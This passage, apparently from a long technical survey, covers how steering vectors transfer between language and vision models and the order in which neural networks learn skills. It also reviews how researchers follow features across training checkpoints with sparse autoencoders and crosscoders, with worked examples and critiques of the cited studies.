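Murphy and Brostow then fitted a rotation between the word vectors of two models on 6,000 words and tested it on 300 others, for 56 ordered pairs of models from different families. The rotation recovered 92% of the steering of the best linear map. This figure measures the vector's side effects on other words, not how strongly it promotes its own word. For example, a push towards "dog" should also raise "puppy" more than "carburetor". To measure these effects, they ranked about 2,500 other words by how much each one rose or fell under the transferred vector, and compared this with the ranking under the receiving model's own vector.

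| Vector | Rank correlation, middle layer | Rank correlation, late layer |
|---|---|---|
| Rotation | 0.78 | 0.72 |
| Best linear map | 0.85 | 0.78 |
| Rotation after rescaling each model's axes | 0.84 | 0.77 |
| Rotation fitted on shuffled words | 0 or below | 0 or below |

The 92% is the ratio of the first two rows. The third row shows that most of the gap comes from the models having different amounts of variance along their axes. But in late layers, the rotation raised the target word's own log-probability by 17.6, the same as the best linear map and slightly more than the model's own vector (17.3).

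Two models can still respond differently to the same word. When each model used its own Jacobian vector, the side effects in different families had a rank correlation of only 0.44–0.51. With vectors from average activations, the correlation was 0.62–0.68. These vectors also transferred slightly better between language models, so the Jacobian has no clear advantage for text alone.

A rotation works well for mapping between two models, even though the theory of identifiability allows any invertible map. To explain this, Murphy and Brostow point out that these models rescale the vector to a fixed length before each layer. Stretching the space would change the result of this step in a way that later weights can't undo, but rotating it would not. The angles between word vectors are therefore a real property of each model. This doesn't explain why two models should have the *same* angles. Murphy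 and Brostow conjecture that the shared structure of the world is the reason.

### From words to images

The same method works between language models and image classifiers. Murphy and Brostow used 19 vision transformers trained on ImageNet's pictures and class numbers, without any text. They fitted a rotation on nearly 600 classes and their names, then used it to move the word vectors of 120 other classes into the classifiers. This multiplied the odds of the target class by about 20 on average, and the effect was positive for all 437 pairs of models. A rotation fitted on shuffled names had almost no effect.

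In log-odds, this is only 23% of the effect of the classifier's own vector, and transfer in the other direction reached 20%. About two-thirds of the increase also went to closely related classes. The transferred vector put the right class above all its relatives in 47% of tests, compared with 29% by chance. So it mostly carries the broad category, which fits the coarse agreement between images and text in neighbour scores.

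Transfer was much stronger into Qwen3-VL, which learned from images with text and answers questions about images. When Murphy and Brostow added a vector for "elephant" minus "dog" to one half of a picture of two dogs, the model reported an elephant in that half only. Such swaps succeeded in 92% of tests, and swaps on whole pictures succeeded in 87%. With the vector added, the model also named the new object for 26% of plain grey images, so the vector partly works by pushing the model toward an answer regardless of the picture.

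The method failed for some vision models. DINOv2 and DINOv3 learn without labels, so Murphy and Brostow trained a linear classifier on top of them to get an output direction for each class. These directions agreed less with those of language models (a neighbour score of 0.140) than when the vision models had random weights (0.174). But the activations of the same vision models did agree with those of language models, with a score of 0.215. For CLIP and a similar model, the agreement came from the text encoder, and image encoders with random weights did about as well as trained ones.

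Murphy and Brostow conclude that the method needs a model trained all the way to a meaningful output. But they also found that V-JEPA 2, a video model whose encoder also learned without labels, could exchange vectors representing actions with ordinary video classifiers. Its classifier has four attention layers, so the type of classifier may matter as much as the training of the encoder.

### Abstract traits

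A single word is unusually easy to transfer because both models have an output embedding for it, and thousands of other words are available for fitting the map. A trait of character or style has no output embedding of its own. Murphy and Brostow tested seven traits in four instruction-tuned models, using vectors computed from average activations and a rotation fitted only on words. The transferred vectors shifted every trait they could test in the right direction. On average, they had 57% of the effect of the receiving model's own vector, though the 95% interval is wide, from 38% to 78%. This average is close to many of Sadeghi and Becker's results for truthfulness and sentiment.

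Some of this loss may have little to do with transfer, because steering vectors for abstract behaviours are unreliable even in the model they come from. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (Braun, 2025) reports this for 36 behaviours of Llama 2 7B Chat. A vector that works on average can have no effect on some prompts and the opposite effect on others, and some behaviours barely change with steering.

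A steering vector is the average of the activation differences between matched pairs of examples. Behaviours could be steered more reliably when these differences pointed in similar directions, and when examples with and without the behaviour were well separated along the vector. Braun suggests that steering fails when a single direction poorly approximates how the model represents the behaviour. Researchers can measure both properties before they try to move a vector to another model.

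Braun also built vectors for the same behaviour from seven types of prompt. The vectors pointed in clearly different directions but worked about equally well, so a low cosine similarity between a transferred vector and the receiving model's own is weak evidence that the transfer failed. A useful baseline would be a second vector built in the receiving model from different prompts, measured by how well it reproduces the first vector's effects on each prompt. If the transferred vector reproduces those effects as well as the second vector does, the experiment has detected no loss from the transfer.

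## In what order do models learn, and is the order the same in each?

Features can transfer between separately trained models, even though ordinary training doesn't guarantee that their embedding spaces will be similar. One possible reason is that models learn the same things in the same order, which would give them fewer opportunities to diverge. For one simple kind of network, we can calculate this order exactly.

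### A network with an exact solution

Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli (2013), in *Exact solutions to the nonlinear dynamics of learning*, studied a network that computes y = W₂W₁x, with two layers of weights and no non-linear function between them. Its training data break down into separate patterns, each linking one direction in the input to one direction in the output. For example, a pattern might link being an animal to the property "moves". The patterns and their strengths s come from the singular value decomposition of the correlations between inputs and outputs.

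For a single pattern, let a be the weight from the input to the hidden layer and b the weight from the hidden layer to the output. The network has fully learned the pattern when ab = s. Gradient descent with small steps gives

τ da/dt = b(s − ab)

τ db/dt = a(s − ab)

where τ is one divided by the learning rate. If a and b start out equal, they stay equal, and the learned strength u = ab follows

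τ du/dt = 2u(s − u)

This is logistic growth. From a starting value u₀, the solution is

u(t) = s / (1 + (s/u₀ − 1)e^(−2st/τ))

so the pattern reaches half its final strength at

t = (τ/2s) ln(s/u₀ − 1)

The table compares a pattern of strength 4 with one of strength 1, both starting from 0.001.

| Strength | 10% learned | 50% learned | 90% learned |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.76τ | 1.04τ | 1.31τ |
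| 1 | 2.35τ | 3.45τ | 4.55τ |

When the network has half learned the strong pattern, it has learned less than 1% of the weak one. Between 1.31τ and 2.35τ it learns little of either, so the error stays nearly flat between two drops.

The steps occur because each layer's update is multiplied by the other layer's weight. While both weights are tiny, the pattern grows exponentially at a rate proportional to s. In a network with only one layer of weights, the equation would be τ du/dt = s − u, and every pattern would be half learned after 0.69τ, whatever its strength.

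The solution assumes uncorrelated inputs and starting weights that keep the patterns from interacting. When the weights start small and random, the patterns compete and learning takes a little longer, but the curves are still a good approximation. A non-linear network behaved similarly on one task, though Saxe and colleagues expected this to depend on the task. A more important limitation is that, in the solution, learning one pattern never makes another easier to learn, whereas real networks can build new features out of old ones.

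### Simple before complex

Networks tend to learn simple functions first, which researchers call simplicity bias. This bias can also determine whether a network learns a feature at all. In *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* (2020), several features of the training data each predicted the label perfectly, but the networks relied only on the simplest one. Scrambling that feature reduced their accuracy to chance, while scrambling all the others had no effect. Two models could therefore have the same features partly because they ignore the same alternatives.

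*Neural Networks Learn Statistics of Increasing Complexity* (2024) describes two kinds of explanation for this bias. The first is based on the architecture, since most of the weight settings that fit the data may compute simple functions. The second is based on the training process, as in the two-layer network.

Language models also start with simple statistics. An n-gram is a sequence of n words, and an n-gram model predicts each word from the n − 1 words before it by counting sequences in the training text. When n = 1, it uses only each word's frequency. In *Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale*, Michaelov, Levy and Bergen (2025) compared n-gram models with 1,418 checkpoints of transformers, Mamba models and RWKV models. The language models' predictions first came to resemble word frequencies, then 2-gram probabilities, and so on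 up to 5-grams. At each step, they also became less similar to predictions based on shorter sequences.

Short sequences are at least as common as the longer ones that contain them, so this order fits the idea that models learn strong patterns first. When Michaelov and colleagues trained all three architectures on the same text, the models' predictions correlated at 0.93 or higher from step 80 on. This is weak evidence of shared features, because at step 80 a model has probably learned little more than which words are common.

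### Skills as discrete units

*The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling* (Michaud, Liu and colleagues, 2023) proposes that everything a model learns comes in discrete units, or quanta. Each unit is a skill or a piece of knowledge that the model either has or lacks, such as continuing a numerical sequence. A model should learn the units that reduce the loss most first.

Suppose the k-th most common skill is needed on a share of examples proportional to k^−(1+α), and each skill reduces the loss equally on the examples that need it. Once a model has learned the first n skills, the remaining loss comes from the rarer ones and is roughly proportional to n^−α. This is a smooth curve, even though the model learns each skill suddenly.

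They tested this on an artificial dataset of 500 tasks. Each input had 100 random bits and a marker identifying the task, and the answer was whether three particular bits contained an odd or even number of ones. With α = 0.4, the tenth task was about 25 times rarer than the first. The loss on each task stayed flat and then dropped, generally earlier for more frequent tasks, while the average loss fell smoothly.

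In real language models, the loss on most tokens improved at several model sizes rather than just one. Michaud and colleagues suggest that these tokens need several skills. But many small jumps can imitate any smooth curve, so this explanation is hard to refute. They say discreteness is probably their riskiest assumption and acknowledge that a smooth process might be a simpler explanation.

The quanta model treats skills as independent. *Physics of Skill Learning* (2025) compares it with a "domino" model, in which the network starts learning one skill when it finishes another. The quanta model predicts that loss falls faster with model size than with training time, while the domino model predicts equal rates. Equal rates seem closer to published results, though the paper doesn't claim that the domino model fully describes them.

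### Grammar in the same order

*The Grammar-Learning Trajectories of Neural Language Models* (Choshen, Hacohen and colleagues, 2021) provided early evidence that separately trained language models learn in the same order. The researchers tested models on BLiMP, a set of 67 grammatical challenges with 1,000 pairs of sentences each. Each pair has a correct sentence, such as "Galileo had talked to Bell", and one with an error, such as "This car had talked to Bell". A model gets a pair right if it gives the correct sentence a higher probability. For each checkpoint, the researchers measured the model's accuracy on each of the 67 challenges, then correlated these accuracies between models.

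Four small GPT-2 models with different starting weights were very highly correlated with one another by step 10,000, when they were still poor at predicting text. A larger GPT-2 correlated above 0.9 with the small ones when the models were equally good at prediction. Correlations with finished models from other sources, including one with an older architecture, were between 0.6 and 0.8. Changing the training text affected the correlation more than changing the seed, but this effect shrank during training.

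Some challenges may be easier for any model, which would also produce high correlations. To check this, Choshen and colleagues compared the small GPT-2 with 5-gram models. Two neural models were most similar when their overall accuracy was about equal, but this wasn't true of a neural model and a 5-gram model. The shared order therefore depends at least partly on something that neural models have in common.

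### The implicit curriculum

*What Do Language Models Learn and When?* (Liu, Sun and colleagues, 2026) extended the question from grammar to a wide range of skills. Its Implicit Curriculum Hypothesis is that models learn skills in a stable order, with composite skills after their parts, even though nobody arranges the training text to teach them in that order.

The researchers wrote 91 tasks. The 53 simple ones include copying a string, forming plurals, naming capitals, translating words and doing arithmetic. The 38 composite ones mostly chain simple steps together, such as turning "run" into "RUNNING". The researchers tested models with 410 million to 13 billion parameters from four families (OLMo-2, OLMo-3, LLM360 and Pythia), using about 20 checkpoints per model. A task counted as learned at the first checkpoint where accuracy passed 80%.

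The models learned tasks in similar orders, with a mean rank correlation of 0.81 between models (range 0.64 to 0.93). They learned copying and simple pronoun questions first, then changes of case, word forms, translation and finally a long tail of harder tasks. The correlation was 0.87 between Amber and Crystal, two LLM360 models trained on very different mixtures of prose and code, so the agreement doesn't require identical data.

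The paper names nine models, but nine models give only 36 pairs, and the 0.81 is an average over 45. The table of correlations includes a tenth model, Pythia-2.8B. Further tests on the original nine show how much the result depends on the definition of "learned":

| A task counts as learned when accuracy | Mean rank correlation | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Reaches 50% | 0.86 | 0.60–0.96 |
| Reaches 80% and stays there for three checkpoints | 0.79 | 0.60–0.96 |
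| Reaches half of the model's own best | 0.53 | 0.09–0.87 |
| Reaches 80% of the model's own best | 0.50 | 0.08–0.77 |

The agreement is therefore strong for fixed thresholds but much weaker for relative ones. Liu and colleagues explain that a relative threshold depends on how good the model eventually becomes. If a small model's best score on a translation task is 10% and a large model's is 90%, half of the best score is 5% for the small model and 45% for the large one. The small model could reach 5% at the first checkpoint with a few lucky answers, so the times at which the two models reach their thresholds measure different things.

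Fixed thresholds have the opposite problem, because they can make the agreement look too strong. Liu and colleagues put all the tasks that a model never learned in a tie for last place. Composite tasks that involve spelling words backwards, for example, usually stayed at zero throughout training. If two models fail to learn the same share q of the tasks and learn the rest in completely unrelated orders, their expected rank correlation is still about

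ρ = 3q / (1 + q + q²)

Suppose two models learn tasks in unrelated orders, but both fail to learn the same third of them. If the unlearned tasks are tied for last, the expected rank correlation between the two orders is still 0.69. It rises to 0.86 if both models fail on the same half. Part of the 0.81 may therefore come from the models failing on the same tasks, rather than from learning the others in a similar order. Recomputing the correlation for only the tasks that both models learn would separate these two effects.

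### Composite tasks and their parts

In 54 of the 76 cases that Liu and colleagues report, the composite task emerged no earlier than either of its parts. In 19 cases it emerged before one part, and in three it emerged before both. "No earlier" includes ties, which are common when 91 tasks share about 20 checkpoints. The paper doesn't explain how 38 composite tasks give 76 cases.

This order would often appear even if learning the parts didn't help a model learn the composite task. If a model turns "run" into "running" correctly 85% of the time and changes case correctly 85% of the time, and its errors are independent, it gets both right only 72% of the time. It has passed the 80% threshold for each part but not for the composite task.

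All three cases in which the composite came before both parts involve finding a first letter. In the paper's examples, the simple version of this task uses a whole sentence, while the composite versions use single words, so the simple version may be harder than the composite ones.

Liu and colleagues also tried to predict learning curves from the models' internal representations. For each task, they computed a task vector, usually by averaging a model's hidden state at the last token of prompts that it answered correctly. They then left out one composite task c and predicted its accuracy at step t from the other tasks' accuracies aⱼ(t):

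â_c(t) = Σ wⱼ aⱼ(t)

The weights wⱼ depend on how close the task vectors are to each other and are the same at every step. Across 26 composite tasks, the mean R² was between 0.68 and 0.84, depending on the model, and the average error was 7 to 20 percentage points. When the prediction used only simple tasks, the average error grew by 13.5 points, so the curves of composite tasks share something that the simple tasks don't capture.

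Here R² is a squared correlation, not explained variance, so it ignores the height and scale of the curve. For OLMo-2 13B, the predictions from simple tasks had an R² of 0.86 even though they were wrong by 24 points on average. Most accuracy curves rise during training, so even unrelated tasks can have highly correlated curves. A useful baseline would be the average curve of all the other tasks. The method also can't forecast a skill the model doesn't have yet, because the task vectors come from correct answers.

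### Categories before individual words

The two-layer network suggests why models might learn broad categories first. Suppose it learns the properties of a robin, a salmon, an oak and a rose. The animals share the property "moves", the plants share "has roots", and each of the four has one property of its own. The pattern for animals has a strength of √3, or about 1.73, and the pattern that separates the robin from the salmon has a strength of 1. If both start at 0.001, the animal pattern is half learned at 2.15τ and the robin-salmon pattern at 3.45τ. At 2.15τ, the network gives the robin a score of 0.28 for "flies" and 0.22 for "swims". The score for "swims" is an overgeneralisation from animals as a group, which later learning corrects.

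*Developmental approach reveals the statistical learning of neural language models* (Wang, Jenkins and Wonnacott, 2026) reports a similar error in tiny transformers trained on an artificial language. Sentences in the language contain words from four categories in a fixed order, with 40 words in each category. Some categories are divided into groups of 20 words and then into groups of 10, which determine which words can follow each other. Early in training, one model correctly predicted that the next word would come from the last category but mixed up the groups within that category, ranking some words that never occurred in that position above words that did.

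They also trained 100 such models and measured the total probability that each gave to the correct category, group of 20 and group of 10. The totals had to rise in that order, because each smaller group is contained in the larger one. The gap between the curves is evidence that the models learned the larger groups first, since all three totals would have risen together if they had learned the smallest groups first. These models had only four dimensions, so larger ones might behave differently.

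Jian and Manning (2026), in *Humans and transformer LMs*, looked for the same order in GPT-2 small, which was trained on real English. We expect a recipient after "give … to the" and a place after "walk … to the". They compared the model's predictions for the next word in such phrases, using 35 verbs like "give" and 36 like "walk". The predictions for the two classes began to differ about 50 training steps before the predictions for verbs within the same class did. For another pair of verb classes, both kinds of difference appeared at the same time. A simple learner based on word counts showed differences between individual verbs first, so they concluded that GPT-2 has a bias towards abstraction.

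Houghton and Kapatsinski (2026), in *Exemplars in Disguise*, showed that this conclusion doesn't follow. They simulated learners that store separate counts for each verb, so nothing learned about "give" can affect "sell". Without random noise, differences between classes still appeared first in 85% of runs. With noise, the order depended on k, which sets how slowly the learner responds to new observations. Differences between individual verbs came first in 98% of runs at k = 0.1, while class differences came first in 70% at k = 1.

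This happens because the two tests aren't equally strict. The test for classes only requires distances between classes to be consistently larger than distances within them, however small both are. The test for individual verbs requires an average distance above 0.01. With distances of 0.004 between classes and 0.002 within them, a learner passes the first test and fails the second. GPT-2 may still learn abstractions first, but the order of these two events can't establish that. The overgeneralisation in the artificial language is better evidence, because a learner with separate counts for each context would have no basis for favouring unseen words from the right category.

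### Frequency, difficulty and composition

Models may learn skills in the same order because the same skills are common in their training text, because the same skills are easy, or because some skills build on others. Minniti, Kulanthaivelu and Sproat (2026), in *Neural Dynamics as the Composition of Quantized Units*, combine these factors in one formula for the time T it takes to learn a skill:

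T ∝ κ / p

Here p is the share of examples that need the skill, and κ is the skill's difficulty given what the model has already learned. Learning simpler skills can lower the κ of a skill composed of them. For example, computing x⁸ directly may be hard, but a network that has learned to square numbers can do it by squaring three times.

The first experiment varied only frequency, using 64 parity tasks of equal complexity. The network tended to learn more common tasks earlier, with a rank correlation of magnitude 0.80. The next experiment used pairs of tasks in which the child task combined the parent's answer with some new bits. The network learned the parents first even when the child tasks were 1.1 times as common, so composition can favour learning the parts first. But frequency overrode this when the child tasks were five times as common, and the network learned most of them before their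 parents, apparently without using the parents' answers.

A skill's frequency is harder to measure in real text. *BabyLM's First Constructions* (2025) compared "let alone" with "much less", which can mean nearly the same thing. "Much less" appeared more often in the training data (765 times against 439), but the model probably learned its "let alone" meaning more slowly. Many of the 765 were ordinary comparisons, such as "worked much less than", so the relevant use was rarer than that count and easier to confuse with others.

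The order of the training text seems to matter less. *Curriculum Learning for LLM Pretraining* (2026) found that rearranging it affected only a few grammatical skills. One arrangement raised accuracy on one type of question by about 9 percentage points on average, with the largest gains in the smallest models and none at 410 million parameters. These figures describe accuracy at the end of training, so they are only indirect evidence about the order in which models learn.

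Liu and colleagues' correlations don't separate these causes. Plurals are far more common than logic puzzles even in text from different sources, so frequency alone could produce much of the agreement.

The order in which models learn skills is also only indirect evidence about their features. Skill tests check only a model's outputs, and Choshen and colleagues point out that models with similar behaviour can have completely different activations. For example, the distilled bird classifiers matched their teacher's accuracy, but one of the teacher's features was almost unreadable in them. A feature may also exist long before the model uses it well enough to pass a test, and one feature may serve many skills. Two models could therefore learn the same skills in the same order using different features, and researchers can rule this out only by tracking the features themselves across checkpoints.

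## How is a feature followed through training?

Following a feature across checkpoints requires matching even within a single model, because training changes the directions of existing features as well as adding new ones. The directions an SAE learns from the last checkpoint may have had a different meaning, or none, at the first. When McCann moved an SAE between an early and a late checkpoint of one Pythia run, its explained variance was negative until a rotation aligned the two spaces. If a latent is inactive at an early checkpoint, the feature may not exist yet, or it may point in another direction.

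### Three ways to follow a feature

The most direct method is to train a separate SAE on each checkpoint and then match their latents. But Paulo and Belrose showed that SAEs trained on the same model with different seeds share only some of their latents, so an unmatched latent is weak evidence that the model gained or lost a feature.

The match rate also depends on how long the SAEs train. *Sparse Autoencoder Attribution Graphs Are Decided at the Margin* (2026) counts two latents as a match if their decoder directions have a cosine similarity above 0.9. For SAEs trained from different seeds, the share of matches rose during training and reached about 20% after 200 million activations. For two SAEs that started from the same weights but saw the data in different orders, the share fell to 30%. Researchers should therefore train every checkpoint's SAE for equally long. If all the SAEs start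 from the same weights, some matches will come from that shared starting point.

In *When Do Concepts Become Functionally Sufficient During Language-Model Training?*, Bernas, Chevalier and colleagues (2026) also analysed each checkpoint separately, using older methods such as principal components instead of SAEs. They then trained an affine map from each checkpoint's coordinates to those of the final one. Across seven models, the mapped coordinates explained essentially none of the variance at the final checkpoint (a median of −0.006). This may be because of how the map was trained. The training loss compared only the relative sizes of the coordinates, so adding the same constant to all of them did not change the loss but could ruin the reconstruction.

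A second method, from Xu, Huang and colleagues' *Tracking the Feature Dynamics in LLM Training* (2024), is to train an SAE on the first checkpoint and fine-tune it on each later one in turn. Each later SAE needed less than a twentieth of the usual training steps, and every latent kept its index. The paper justifies the method with a theorem that one step with learning rate η moves an activation by at most ηLG, if the gradient has a size of at most G and a change in the weights changes the activations by at most L times as much. But checkpoints can be 1,000 steps apart, which makes the limit 1,000 times as large, so the theorem doesn't guarantee that a latent keeps its meaning.

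In Pythia-410M, some latents responded to the same token throughout training. Others changed meaning, or began as noise and later came to respond to a word or concept. When a latent changes meaning, the model may have lost the old feature, or the SAE may have reused the latent while the model kept the feature.

Xu and colleagues therefore also used a measure that doesn't depend on the early SAEs. For each latent, they took the 25 tokens that activated it most at the final checkpoint. At every earlier checkpoint, they scored how similar the model's vectors for these tokens were to each other, relative to vectors for random tokens. For latents that respond to a single token, the score was typically high from the start, as expected, since even an untrained model gives every occurrence of "century" the same input embedding. For latents that respond to a concept, the score mostly rose gradually.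 Because the method starts from the final checkpoint, it can't detect features that the model lost during training.

They also found that a latent's decoder direction often kept moving after its meaning had stopped changing. Repeatedly fine-tuning the SAE could cause some of this movement. Fine-tuning it again on an unchanged checkpoint would show how much.

The third method is a crosscoder trained on several checkpoints together. Each latent keeps the same index across checkpoints, but its decoder vector can change direction from one checkpoint to the next. The vector's length shows how much the latent contributes at each checkpoint. The main drawbacks are that the crosscoder can't be trained until all the checkpoints are available, and that training it takes more compute as the number of checkpoints grows.

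### When a latent matters

Bayazit, Mueller and Bosselut (2025), in *Crosscoding Through Time*, used crosscoders to study how models learn subject-verb agreement. They chose checkpoints around large changes in accuracy or in the middle layer's activations. Pythia-1B's accuracy, for example, rose from near chance to over 90% between 128 million and 4 billion training tokens. They then trained crosscoders with 16,384 latents on pairs and triplets of checkpoints from Pythia-1B, OLMo-1B and BLOOM-1B.

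To find out when a latent affects the model's answers, they started from the score

m = log p(wrong verb) − log p(right verb)

The indirect effect of a latent, IE, is the increase in m when the latent is switched off. Suppose a model continues "The octopi" with "have" 60% of the time and "has" 20% of the time. If switching off a latent changes these to 50% and 30%, m rises from −1.10 to −0.51, so the indirect effect is 0.59. Bayazit and colleagues estimated these effects from gradients, which is much faster than switching off every latent in turn. The relative indirect effect then compares checkpoints:

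RelIE at checkpoint c = |IE at c| / sum of |IE| over all checkpoints

If the effect is 0.59 at the first checkpoint, 0.30 at the second and 0.10 at the third, the relative effects are 0.60, 0.30 and 0.10. The table shows some latents from the Pythia crosscoder.

| Latent responds to | 1 billion tokens | 4 billion | 286 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| The ending "-ans", as in "vans" | 0.53 | 0.33 | 0.15 |
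| The noun "woman" | 0.55 | 0.10 | 0.34 |
| Plural nouns for people | 0.02 | 0.68 | 0.30 |
| Nouns formed from verbs, such as "performance" | 0.00 | 0.18 | 0.82 |
| Prepositions | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.99 |

Early in training, Pythia relies on latents for particular words and endings, and later it relies more on latents for grammatical categories. The people who labelled the latents didn't see these scores, so the scores can't have influenced the labels. Two of the latents that matter mainly at the last checkpoint are exceptions to the trend, because they respond to line breaks, which is hardly more abstract than responding to "woman".

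BLOOM, trained on text in many languages, showed a related trend. At 6 billion tokens, it had a latent for main verbs in English only. By 341 billion, more of its ten most important latents were the same across languages, especially those written in the Latin alphabet, while Hindi and Arabic shared fewer.

The relative effect has two weaknesses. It ignores signs, so a latent that helps at one checkpoint and hurts at another can look equally useful at both. Bayazit and colleagues also set effects below 0.1 to zero. If they did this before taking the ratio, a latent with an effect of 0.11 at one checkpoint and 0.09 at another would seem to matter only at the first.

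The relative indirect effect was tested by switching off important latents one at a time and measuring the effects at two checkpoints. The ratio of the measured effects had an average rank correlation of about 0.95 with the relative indirect effect. With the relative decoder norm, the average correlation was 0.79 for Pythia and 0.84 for OLMo. The 0.95 correlation mostly shows that the gradient estimate is accurate, since the ratio and the relative indirect effect describe the same effects. The lower correlations show that the length of a decoder direction is a rougher guide to when a latent matters.

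### Shared, new and lost latents

Bayazit and colleagues list the latents that ranked among the ten most important at any of three checkpoints, grouped by when they mattered. Counting the entries gives:

| Latent matters mainly at | Pythia (1, 4 and 286 billion tokens) | OLMo (4, 33 and 3,048 billion) | BLOOM (6, 55 and 341 billion) |
|---|---|---|---|
| First checkpoint only | 0 | 5 | 6 |
| First and second | 4 | 1 | 3 |
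| Second only | 7 | 4 | 1 |
| Second and third | 1 | 5 | 1 |
| Third only | 9 | 7 | 6 |
| First and third | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| All three | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| Total | 24 | 23 | 20 |

In each model, 10 or 11 of the listed latents had lost most of their importance by the last checkpoint, and 6 to 9 were important mainly at that checkpoint. Pythia's accuracy hardly changed between 4 and 286 billion tokens, so testing its outputs would not have shown this change in which latents mattered.

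These counts cover only a few of the 16,384 latents. A top-ten list also exaggerates change, because a latent can drop out of it after losing only a little importance. Among Pythia's 100 most important latents, those ranked highest were mainly shared between the second and third checkpoints.

Bayazit and colleagues report that crosscoders work less well when the checkpoints are far apart. The clearest case is OLMo at 33 and 3,048 billion tokens, where 425 latents were never active, compared with none at 2 and 4 billion. Pythia at 4 and 286 billion tokens, a similar ratio, had only nine. Replacing activations with reconstructions also raised next-token loss more for late checkpoints, but the distance between checkpoints is probably not the cause. The added loss for Pythia's checkpoint at 4 billion tokens was 0.18 when it was paired with the checkpoint at 1 billion, and 0.15 when it was paired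 with the one at 286 billion. Late checkpoints start with a lower loss, so reconstruction errors raise it more.

### When features appear

*Evolution of Concepts in Language Model Pre-Training* follows features in much finer steps. Its crosscoders cover 32 checkpoints of Pythia-160M and Pythia-6.9B, from step 0 to step 143,000, including all 20 available before step 10,000. The largest crosscoder has 98,304 latents. The researchers measured how far a feature had developed at each checkpoint by the length of its latent's decoder vector.

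Some features already exist in the untrained network. They mostly respond to particular tokens, weaken suddenly around step 128, recover, and then slowly fade. Most of the others begin to form around step 1,000. Some of these form suddenly and others gradually, so the results don't settle whether models learn in discrete units.

Once formed, most features last for more than 60% of the checkpoints. This can be a larger share of the training steps, because 11 of the 32 checkpoints come before step 1,000. A feature that appears at step 1,000 and lasts to the end is present at only 21 checkpoints, or 66%.

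More complex features tend to appear later. In Pythia-6.9B, features that respond to the previous token mostly arise between steps 1,000 and 5,000. Induction features, which detect a repeating sequence and help predict its next token, mostly arise between steps 10,000 and 100,000. But when a language model rated the complexity of 100 features, the correlation between a feature's rating and when it was strongest was only 0.31, which accounts for about a tenth of the variance.

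A crosscoder could make features seem to appear later than they do, because the shrinkage that Minder and colleagues found in crosscoders for two models could also hide a weak feature at an early checkpoint. To check the decoder lengths, the researchers trained linear probes at every checkpoint to predict when each latent is active. A probe's error had an average correlation of −0.87 with the latent's decoder length, so the lengths largely reflect how readable a feature is.

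### How their directions turn

The decoder directions of features that form during training are nearly perpendicular before and after step 1,000. After that, they turn slowly and stay noticeably similar to their final directions. This fits McCann's comparison, in which the Pythia space at step 3,000 already resembled the one at step 143,000.

The change at step 1,000, which the researchers describe as a drastic turn, may mostly reflect features forming rather than established directions turning. Before a feature forms, its decoder vector is very short and has almost no effect on the reconstruction, so training hardly determines where it points. An arbitrary direction in 768 dimensions is almost always nearly perpendicular to any other. Features that exist from the start would better test whether the whole space turns.

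### Statistics first, features later

The loss falls rapidly before step 1,000, although few new features have formed. During this period, the model's predictions come to match the frequencies of single tokens and pairs of tokens, and the loss approaches the lowest value possible for a model that uses only these frequencies. The researchers therefore divide training into a statistical learning phase and a feature learning phase. The first phase agrees with Michaelov and colleagues' finding that language models begin with short n-grams.

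As further evidence, they measured how much room each feature has. For a feature with decoder direction dᵢ, the measure is

Dᵢ = ‖dᵢ‖² / Σⱼ (d̂ᵢ · dⱼ)²

where d̂ᵢ is dᵢ scaled to length 1, and the sum runs over all features, including i itself. A feature at right angles to all others has a D of 1. In the pentagon, each of the five features has a D of 0.4, which adds up to 2, the number of dimensions. In Pythia, the total first fell and then rose around the turning point. For Pythia-160M, it reached about 70% of the available dimensions. The researchers suggest that the model first compresses the features it started with to make room for new ones.

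The phases are less distinct than their names imply. A direction for a frequent pair of tokens is both a statistic and a feature, and the crosscoder may miss features that are too weak or too dense for its sparse code.

### One feature in several latents

A crosscoder latent can also appear or disappear when the model's feature doesn't. In the largest Pythia-160M crosscoder, three latents respond to long passages of repeated text, each during a different part of training, with no overlap. At each checkpoint after step 2,000, almost exactly one latent represents the concept, but the total number that represent it over the course of training grows with the size of the dictionary. The crosscoder apparently divides one gradually changing feature into several latents.

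The researchers found this only in rare cases, mostly among features that are often active. Still, some of the new and lost latents that Bayazit and colleagues list could have the same cause. In Pythia, one latent for line breaks matters at the first and last checkpoints, and two others matter mainly at the last. Before counting latents as new or lost, researchers should check whether each one that disappears was replaced by another with a similar direction and meaning.

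### Features lost to a new task

A network that learns a second task often forgets the first. *Putting a Face to Forgetting* (Masip, van de Ven and colleagues, 2026) explains this by changes to individual features. The vector that represents a feature can turn or change in length. If it turns towards another feature's vector, or shrinks while overlapping with others, the feature has less room by the measure D above, and later layers can't fully recover it. If the vector turns without the feature losing room, the information is still there, but later layers still read from the old direction. Retraining those layers is enough to restore performance on the first task.

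They worked out the changes for a simple model that reads its output along a direction w. On average, a training step with learning rate η on the new task changes the direction φᵢ of feature i by

Δφᵢ = −η (Σⱼ γⱼSᵢⱼ − βᵢ) w

Here γⱼ = w·φⱼ is the weight w gives feature j, Sᵢⱼ is the average product of the activities of features i and j in the new data, and βᵢ is the average product of feature i's activity and the correct output. If feature i is never active in the new data, Sᵢⱼ and βᵢ are zero, so its direction stays the same.

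Suppose the model has a single feature with direction (1, 0), always active with strength 1, and the old task reads it along (1, 0). The new task reads it along (0.6, 0.8) and has a target output of −1. Then γ is 0.6, S is 1 and β is −1, so the bracket equals 1.6. With η = 0.1, the direction moves to about (0.90, −0.13), and the old task's reading drops from 1 to 0.90. The damage is greatest when both tasks use the same feature but require opposite outputs from it. Weight decay, which shrinks all weights a little at every step, can also make unused features fade.

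In the toy experiments, deeper networks did worse. Masip and colleagues also used crosscoders to trace features in a vision transformer as it learned the image collection CIFAR-10 in successive parts. The analysis is useful for ordinary training too, because it distinguishes between two reasons a probe trained at one checkpoint can fail at the next. The model may have lost the feature, or it may still have the feature in a form the old probe can't detect. Retraining the probe shows which has happened.

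### Do two models form features in the same order?

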